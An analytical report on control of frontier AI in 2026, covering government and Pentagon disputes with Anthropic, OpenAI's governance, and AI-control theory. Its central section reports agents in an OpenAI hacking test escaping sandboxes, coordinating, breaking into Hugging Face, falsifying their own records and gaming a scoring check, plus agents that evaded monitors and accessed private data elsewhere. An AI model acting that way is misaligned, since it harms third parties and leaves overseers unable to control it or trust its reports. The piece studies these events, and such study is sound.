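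Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested the Amazon findings with the government and Amazon. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all the models Anthropic tried could write the same code. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and to tell them about serious bypasses.

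Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the danger look small. Officials also had to make their decision before anyone had finished testing whether the technique would unlock anything worse. Still, if weaker models could do the same things, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep those abilities from attackers. One of the models Anthropic tested was Kimi K2.7. Its developer, Moonshot, usually publishes its models' weights, which puts them largely beyond the reach of an American order.

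For 18 days, Anthropic lost much of its authority over who could use Fable 5, though it kept the weights and operational control of the model. The order took effect so quickly because Anthropic hosted the model itself and could switch it off. Hosting the model kept rivals from copying it but also made it easy for a government to stop. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

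### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A separate dispute began when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. At the time, Pentagon officials denied planning either of the uses Anthropic wanted to exclude and objected to a supplier setting limits beyond the law. They also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private production for national defence, but did not do so.

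On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the designations let the government bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged them in two courts and got opposite results.

In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the first designation. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep Anthropic as a supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the government, as a customer, may reject a company's terms but may not use its other powers to punish the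 company for them.

A month later the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* traces the difference to the wording of the two laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers interference by "any person". The majority also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about AI safety.

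Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The majority found it reasonable to worry that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions interfere with its plans. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November.

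Anthropic kept its authority over Claude in one sense, because it refused the Pentagon's terms and nobody forced it to accept them. But it lost the Pentagon, a large customer, and business with the Pentagon's contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break in February. A company can keep its own model from being used for a purpose it rejects, but it often can't prevent that use if a competitor sells something similar.

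### Should private companies have this authority?

Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, argues in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that governments should own the most powerful AI. He starts from the developers' own warnings that their technology could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. He thinks asking companies and countries to restrain themselves won't work, because each expects a less careful rival to win if it stops racing. Governments never left nuclear weapons to the market, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. He suggests, half seriously, that the European Union buy Anthropic.

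The EU would struggle to buy Anthropic. Daalder mentions estimates that the company could raise a trillion dollars or more by selling shares to the public, while the EU's annual budget is around €190 billion. The American government can block foreign takeovers on security grounds and would almost certainly block this one. Even if the sale went through, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would keep competing, and Anthropic's researchers could leave to join them. Public ownership would end the race only if it covered all the leading competitors, which would require an agreement between the US and China.

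One reader replied to Daalder that control of nuclear weapons depended on scarce material and visible factories, which AI lacks. The reader also thought that a state does not need to buy a company when it can freeze the owner's bank accounts. Governments can use gentler means to decide what a dangerous technology is for, without owning every organisation that works on it. Private companies own most American nuclear power stations under government licences, and contractors have run the country's weapons laboratories and factories for decades.

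Governments have also been careless with dangerous technology. Anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and the NSA's hacking tools were stolen. Critics of nationalisation worry even more about a government that controls the most capable AI as well as the police and the army. The Pentagon dispute can support either side, depending on whether one distrusts companies or governments more. Daalder's side argues that an unelected company should not decide what an elected government's army may do, while his opponents see value in somebody being able to refuse mass surveillance.

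Nationalisation would transfer authority from developers to officials, and the case for it is strongest if competition makes developers careless. But nationalisation would not by itself make a model easier to correct or stop.

### Who controls the developer?

Companies can also lose control from within. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and a non-profit board still governed the business in 2023. Investors could not vote the directors out, because the founders wanted the board to be free to put its mission before profit. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

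The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they couldn't keep him out. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computers, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and that the dispute had put in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. In Teece's terms, Microsoft and the staff had the complementary assets and could have rebuilt much of the company somewhere else.

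A board might still be able to stop a dangerous project. OpenAI's directors gave the public and staff very little explanation, and a law firm's review for the new board found that they had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. A board with clear evidence of danger might have kept more employees on its side. OpenAI has since given its board's safety committee the power to delay releases, but the committee would face the same pressure if a delay threatened the value of employees' shares.

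Staff can also push for caution. Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026), a Hungarian article based on Axios reporting, describes arguments inside OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 over whether to release their next models, or even to train more. Axios had more than two dozen sources, but Portfolio notes that the Axios report contained no measurements that would let outsiders judge the danger. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had already delayed training a recent model to strengthen safety.

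OpenAI has also begun to let outside researchers examine its unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. One group, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models sabotage work or hide what they are doing. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can study only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property.

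## Do AI systems stay within the limits their developers set?

A developer can lose operational control of a model even when it has kept the model from thieves, rivals and officials. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had stolen the agents or told them to attack anyone. OpenAI was able to shut them down once it knew, but it did not find out until a week after the attack ended.

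### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, closed computing environments that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from each other. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

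OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents contacted one another although they should have been isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and around 700 of them took part in the attack.

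Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. The agents were instructed to exploit one particular flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway.

The two reports differ on why hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to the test, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents could already produce the right answers by a forbidden method, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the program to check how they had got them. They were trying to get around this check, but OpenAI had never set one up.

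METR's explanation fits the messages better, because many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. METR also found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Their reasoning often mentioned helping their peers.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private stores of code, and copied credentials and some private data. They went from access to one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*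 quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. METR found small experiments of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it studied, all apparently aimed at the scoring program rather than human readers. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the false entries appeared in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied.

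### How long it took OpenAI to notice

Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Many of the agents had already stopped early the day before, and METR does not know why. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

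On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alarm about the company's internal research systems, where agents had gained administrator access. On 20 July staff compared findings with Hugging Face and realised that OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible for the break-in. This was nine days after the break-in began and 12 days after the agents first reached the internet.

OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Over the next few days it shut down the research model and closely related models, although it found one more version still running on 29 July.

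Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. They rebuilt it and allowed the tests to resume two days later, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

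OpenAI's responders fixed the damaged service they found, but the people in charge of incident response did not grasp the importance of the messages between agents. If they had suspended the tests until they understood those messages, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened. Knight Capital had made a similar mistake before its trading disaster, when it repaired one fault without asking what else might go wrong.

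### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem. The Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The first incident happened in April, at least three months before the public heard of it. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had published software that ran on 15 systems. Meta has also disclosed that a model reached real organisations during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

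In September OpenAI published six more cases under a new disclosure policy. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in one case an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". Later that month the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites during the summer. *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (YAC News, 2026) describes an Australian investigation into an agent that had read non-public files on a government server and written its own files there.

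Some incidents happened outside tests. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* summarises a Reuters review of internal posts at Meta, more than 24 of which described unprompted actions by the company's Muse agent. One employee found that Muse had read their private messages in the encrypted app Signal, and said they had never given it access. Meta called the incidents isolated and blamed several on *hallucination*, in which a model makes things up.

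The article also reports that two of xAI's agents tried 31 times in five days to get into employees' accounts at NewCore, a security company. All the attempts failed, but one employee had told one of the agents four times not to act on its own. NewCore sells protection against AI agents, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the case. Google's Gemini agents were involved in an unsanctioned attempt to hack a non-profit.

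In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI said it suspected but was not certain that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). If so, a safety measure created a new danger, like the bomber that watched over the radar at Thule.

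The developers' part in these incidents varied.

| Incident | Did the developer prevent it, notice it or learn of it? |
|---|---|
| Messages between OpenAI agents, May to early July | Noticed, but let the tests continue |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Learned of it a week after it ended |
| Takeover of OpenAI's research systems, 19 July | Noticed the same day, after ten days of lesser intrusions |
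| Anthropic's three breaches, from April | Did not prevent them, and disclosed them in July |
| Meta's Muse reading private messages | Learned of it from an employee |
| xAI's attempts on NewCore accounts | The attempts failed, and NewCore reported them |

This list makes prevention look rarer than it is. When a sandbox stops an agent, there is usually no victim and no announcement. OpenAI's report mentions attempts that failed in July. People outside the companies don't know how many attempts have been blocked, so they can't work out how often the barriers hold.

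### What an 8% rate can tell us

AISI, the British government's testing institute, has published one of the few rates of unsanctioned actions by AI systems. In August 2026 it reported on 122 test runs with safeguards switched off. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, its staff found unsanctioned actions, 19 in total.

With so few runs, this result is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 4.5% and 14%. That range applies only to similar models doing similar tasks under the same conditions. A customer who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday doesn't give it hacking tools or a reason to use them, and the product has its safeguards on.

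Safeguards seem to help a great deal. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its products, models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. If AISI's rate fell by the same factor, which is a generous assumption, it would be about 0.08%. A company running a million agent sessions a day would still have around 800 with an unsanctioned action. Most of these actions would probably be trivial, but a developer with that many customers can't rely only on their being rare.

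Models may also behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian report on an OpenAI article of 3 December, reports that more capable models increasingly notice signs of an artificial test and adjust to what they think the developer expects. This could make test results too optimistic. But in one OpenAI study, the models that reasoned this way most obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, so test results can also be too pessimistic.

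Testing agents one at a time to get a rate per run would also miss almost all of the risk from agents influencing one another. If 1,000 isolated agents each have an 8% chance of misbehaving, about 80 will. In July, however, one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others within hours, and nearly all of the agents already in contact joined the attack.

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI responded to the July attack by slowing some of its work. In August it said it had paused *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

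On 20 September a research model in training got past the new restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's 18 November safety statement, OpenAI stopped that run, then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the incidents involving American government sites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

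OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. Previously, a research project had a stop mechanism only if it built its own. The new control fixes that weakness, but the main problem in July was that, for weeks, nobody who knew about the agents' behaviour thought it serious enough to order a shutdown.

This makes the new monitoring system more important. OpenAI wants it to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. Together with the 35-second stop, this would limit an incident to about an hour from detection, compared with the 13 hours in which the agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before that break-in. The estimate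 is plausible, but the company made it after it knew what to look for.

In the clearest example of prevention, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI gave up the sales, never released the model to the public, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

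Anthropic was less willing to stop. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued in a 186-page risk report that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. But in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted outside hacking tests and suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

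On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision.

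These measures cost money. OpenAI's expanded monitoring increases the computing it needs during development by about 20%, and the company has said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Both companies paused anyway, which is some evidence that AI companies sometimes put caution ahead of competition. But the pauses lasted weeks, and neither company has shown that it would accept a much longer one while its rivals continued.

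### Early warning or faulty tests?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she personally considers the July attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, counts it as a significant loss of control because agents broke into Hugging Face and also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing systems. On this reading, the incidents show that control weakens as models become more capable.

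OpenAI's own data give this view some support. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe forbidden systems increased as training went on. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program but instead obtained a copy of the original and submitted that, and the training process rewarded it. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the unauthorised exchange of messages. OpenAI had rewarded persistence, which makes agents useful, without reliably teaching them when to give up.

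The growing number of reported incidents is weaker evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents, but no court has tested the claim. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that leading developers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Developers started looking much harder for incidents after July, so some of the increase must come from better detection.

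Amodei has gone further than Russell or Cotra, warning in September that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nothing of the kind has happened. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* notes that when several American companies and the aviation authority suffered computer failures in November, the homeland security secretary speculated about superintelligence. Investigators attributed the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

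OpenAI gives a milder explanation of the July attack, calling it an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. The agents were working on hacking tasks with safeguards off, they did little damage, and people stopped them. On this account, the remedy is better testing and security, because engineers can remove impossible tasks from a test and restore the safeguards.

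This explanation fits the events of July well but later events less well. In September, a model reached the internet after OpenAI had rebuilt its defences and paused to check them. Meta's Muse read private messages in ordinary use, when nobody had given it an impossible test. But OpenAI stopped the September run before anyone reported serious harm outside the company, which suggests that it had become better at responding.

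Both sides claim more than the evidence supports. AI models have repeatedly got past their developers' barriers, and the developers have sometimes been slow to find out. But people regained control every time, with modest effort and expense. Bengio and colleagues count an incident as a loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so none of these incidents qualifies. The agents in July were also trying to pass a test, and there is little sign that they were trying to escape human control. The fact that people could still stop them is weak evidence that people could stop agents that resist, which some theories of AI behaviour predict.

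### Who checks the developers' ratings?

Developers rate the danger of their own models. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its highest rating, "Critical", for hacking ability and its second-highest, "High", for biological and chemical risks. It was the first model the company released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. These ratings describe what a model could do, so a model with a high rating may still stay within its limits.

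OpenAI's tests of behaviour gave mixed results, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores amount to losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. His criticism is strongest for monitoring, since OpenAI's plan for catching the next incident relies heavily on reading the model's written reasoning.

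METR's investigation is the most detailed outside check so far, but it had tight limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. METR said the report explains any important omissions. The team did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or the training that had led to the behaviour. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

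OpenAI's November agreements cover outside researchers from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of that pledge. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

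## What changes when the technology can act for itself?

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 expected a program to check their work, so they looked for a way around the check. Reactors and viruses don't anticipate what people will do. An AI system that makes plans and changes them when people interfere may have more in common with an employee, a regent or an army than with a machine.

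The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that an AI agent whose goals conflicted with its developer's might try to prevent the developer from correcting it. A plane crash or a nuclear meltdown can do terrible damage, but the damage is passive, and radioactive dust doesn't try to avoid the people cleaning it up.

### Aguirre's case against control

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that people could not keep meaningful control of a superintelligence. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence and presents his paper alongside that campaign in *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025). But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who has no such campaign to promote, writes in *Import AI 435* (2025) that arguments like Aguirre's are getting harder to rebut.

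Aguirre's definition of meaningful control requires that people be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency.

This is a demanding standard. Hospital managers can't follow everything a surgeon does or rewrite the surgeon's goals, but they can set limits, overrule decisions and dismiss people. Chin and colleagues go further, suggesting that humanity could keep control of what it cares about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling AI systems. But the requirements depend on each other, because managers who can't recognise a bad decision won't know when to overrule it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) takes a similar point from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people can contest power only if they can tell when someone is using it arbitrarily.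 Hospital managers can ask a second surgeon, but if an AI system surpassed every human expert, they would have to ask another AI.

One of Aguirre's three arguments that control would fail is that control is adversarial. It sets people against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and he thinks they would lose no matter what restrictions they began with.

This assumes that the AI would oppose them. The usual reason for expecting opposition is that money, computers and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* distinguishes the claim that power is useful for many goals from the claim that superintelligent systems would pursue it. Most people could use more money, for example, but few rob banks. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* argues that even an AI with the wrong goals would be more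 likely to cooperate with people or avoid them than to subjugate them. Its examples come from groups in which every member has some power, so they are less reassuring if people become too weak to be worth cooperating with.

The adversarial argument also assumes that the more capable side wins. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* claims that history often shows the stronger party dictating the future. But a clever prisoner usually stays in prison, because the guards have the keys and the guns. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can prevent as

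*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

and points out that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate. Neither quantity has an agreed measure. The reverse also holds, since fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy enough of them.

Aguirre also cites theoretical results. A well-known one, from *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), is that no checker can always tell whether a program would ever harm people. If such a checker existed, engineers could give it a program that runs some other program to the end and then does harm. The checker's answer would reveal whether the other program ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide this for every program. But developers don't have to judge every possible program. They could refuse to run any system they can't verify, although nobody can yet verify a large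 AI model in this way.

Aguirre's argument from *incommensurability* applies even if the AI shares people's goals. He imagines a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff experience 400 hours, or ten working weeks. They mean well, but they can't wait that long for every decision, so they find ways to work around the executive.

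People could respond by requiring human approval before an AI takes certain actions. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) recommends physical keys and rules that require several people to approve an action. But it says such barriers can't stop an AI that bypasses them and acts at once, as it might with electronic payments or the settings of a data centre. At Knight Capital, a far simpler program acting at that speed did serious damage in 45 minutes.

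Aguirre's remaining argument is about the people who build AI. Companies are racing each other, customers want to delegate more, and AI systems might spread on their own. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) also argues that each company can slow itself down but can't slow the others. These pressures are a good reason to expect careless development, but they don't show that careful development would fail. Aguirre accepts that developers might in theory build a controllable superintelligence by extending its abilities gradually and proving mathematically that it will behave as intended, though he thinks they would have to reverse nearly all of their present priorities. His case is therefore mainly about the present course of development, and it is weaker as a claim that control is impossible on any course.

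He also expects AI to improve itself very quickly once it reaches roughly human ability. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives an unusual reason to doubt this. In the paper's economic model, an AI would refuse to switch on a more powerful successor because it would foresee facing the same control problem as its human makers. The result depends on the AI being far-sighted and unable to make its successor share its goals.

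### Are smarter agents worse agents?

Economists have long studied conflicts between principals and the agents who act on their behalf. Their work became part of the argument about AI in 2019, after the researcher Paul Christiano described how AI could cause a catastrophe without a sudden takeover. He expected AI to become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as higher profits or fewer complaints to the police, at the expense of what people want. Some systems might also come to seek influence for its own sake, until so many failed at once that people couldn't recover.

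The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this conflicts with what economists know about agents. An agent can earn *agency rents*, which are extra gains it gets because the person it works for can't see everything it knows and does. Hanson thought these rents would grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI does twice as much for people, they may lose twice as much to it, but they still come out ahead. He noted that economic models usually assume agents are perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet the rents in these models are still modest. He doubted that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do worse with cleverer advisers.

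A textbook model shows where the rents come from. Suppose that doing a job properly costs the agent *c* in effort. The job succeeds with probability *p* if the agent works and *q* if the agent shirks. The employer sees only the result and can't fine the agent for failing, so the bonus for success must be at least *c* ÷ (*p* − *q*) to make work worthwhile. After subtracting the cost of the effort, the agent expects to gain

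rent = *c* × *q* ÷ (*p* − *q*)

If the effort costs $10,000 and proper work succeeds 90% of the time, the results are:

| Chance of success if the agent shirks | Bonus for success | Expected rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12,500 | $1,250 |
| 40% | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| 80% | $100,000 | $80,000 |

The agent's intelligence doesn't appear in the formula. The agent's rent rises when it is harder to tell from the result whether the agent worked, so a smarter agent earns a higher rent only if it is better at hiding what it did. This supports Hanson. But the agent in the model can only work or shirk. It cannot forge the result, empty the employer's bank account or take over the firm.

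In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected that economists study agents who live under strong institutions. The worst betrayals are rare there because courts and rivals punish them. In politics, where institutions have often been weaker, agents have done much worse. Edward V of England was twelve, the age in Hanson's example, when his uncle and protector took the throne in 1483 and probably had him killed. In Siam, the ten-year-old king Athitayawong lasted 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong thought nobody should count on institutions to detect and punish betrayal by powerful AI, though he did not claim to know whether they could. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly argues that licences, lawsuits and sanctions work only against somebody the state can compel.

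Armstrong's example of the Guangxu Emperor of China is weaker, because he was in his late twenties when the dowager empress Cixi confined him in 1898. One reader also objected that deposed children are evidence about the gap in ability only if advisers depose children more often than adults. Six English kings came to the throne as minors between 1216 and 1547: Henry III, Edward III, Richard II, Henry VI, Edward V and Edward VI. Only Edward V lost the throne as a child, though Richard II and Henry VI lost it as adults. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they don't suggest that a medieval king's main danger was being outwitted by his advisers. The nobles around a child king also watched each other, which fits Armstrong's point about rivals.

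In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined what the formal models could settle. They asked Christiano whether his scenario needed unusually large rents, and he said it didn't, because ordinary rents could make AI systems rich as a group. People might be richer too, but they would have a smaller share of influence over the future and would be in danger in a conflict. The models calculate how much an agent can extract while doing its job. Like a model of wages, which doesn't predict whether an employee will buy a gun and shoot the employer, they don't predict what the agent will do with the money afterwards.

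Carlier and Davidson also found that in most models, the principal knows every action open to the agent. Many warnings about AI start from the opposite assumption, that an AI will find a harmful action nobody thought of. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that one could easily write a model in which an ignorant principal rewards a disaster, and that economists may have given it little attention because the conclusion is so immediate. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent, so Hanson was right that economists had not found smarter agents to be worse, but economists had rarely studied the question.

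They agreed with Armstrong that most models assume enforceable contracts, but thought this was reasonable for AI of roughly human ability, or if other powerful AIs did the enforcing. They also said people would stop using AI systems that they couldn't hold to an agreement. That is reassuring only if people notice in time and can still stop. Competition might also keep rents low, since an employer can cheaply run many AI agents and pick the best. But the agents in July 2026 helped each other instead of competing, and Hanson himself lists agents' ability to coordinate among the things that make agency harder.

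### The mamluks, Cortés and the East India Company

Carlier and Davidson suggested that rulers killed by their own guards might be a closer comparison than firms and employees. Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, built his power on *mamluks*, soldiers he had bought as slaves, trained, and freed on condition that they stayed in his service. Rulers preferred such men because they had no families nearby to compete for their loyalty. Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a French crusading army was invading Egypt, and his son Turanshah succeeded him. The mamluks helped destroy the invading army, but Turanshah began giving their positions to his own followers. On 2 May 1250, a group of mamluks killed him.

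The mamluks first put al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, on the throne. Three months later Aybak, one of their commanders, took power, with a young member of the old dynasty as a figurehead. Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. Historians disagree about how loyal the soldiers had been to al-Salih. He kept command of them until he died, but any loyalty their training had produced did not extend to his son.

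Hernán Cortés disobeyed his superior from the start. In October 1518 Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, appointed him to explore and trade on the Mexican coast, without authority to found a colony. Velázquez soon became suspicious and tried to replace him, but Cortés sailed anyway, with about 500 soldiers. On the coast his men founded the town of Veracruz. Its council, made up of his supporters, declared that he answered directly to the king. In 1520 Velázquez sent a larger force to arrest him. Cortés captured its commander and recruited most of the soldiers.

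After Cortés conquered the Aztec capital, the king made him governor of New Spain in 1522. Velázquez never regained control of his agent and died two years later. But the Spanish crown kept control of Cortés. It gradually took over most of his powers and sent a viceroy to rule in 1535.

The English East India Company changed more slowly. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on trade with Asia in 1600. Its victory at Plassey in 1757 made it the dominant power in Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. The company's directors were a real example of Aguirre's slow executive. Letters between London and Calcutta commonly took about six months each way, so the directors could learn of a war after their officers had fought it.

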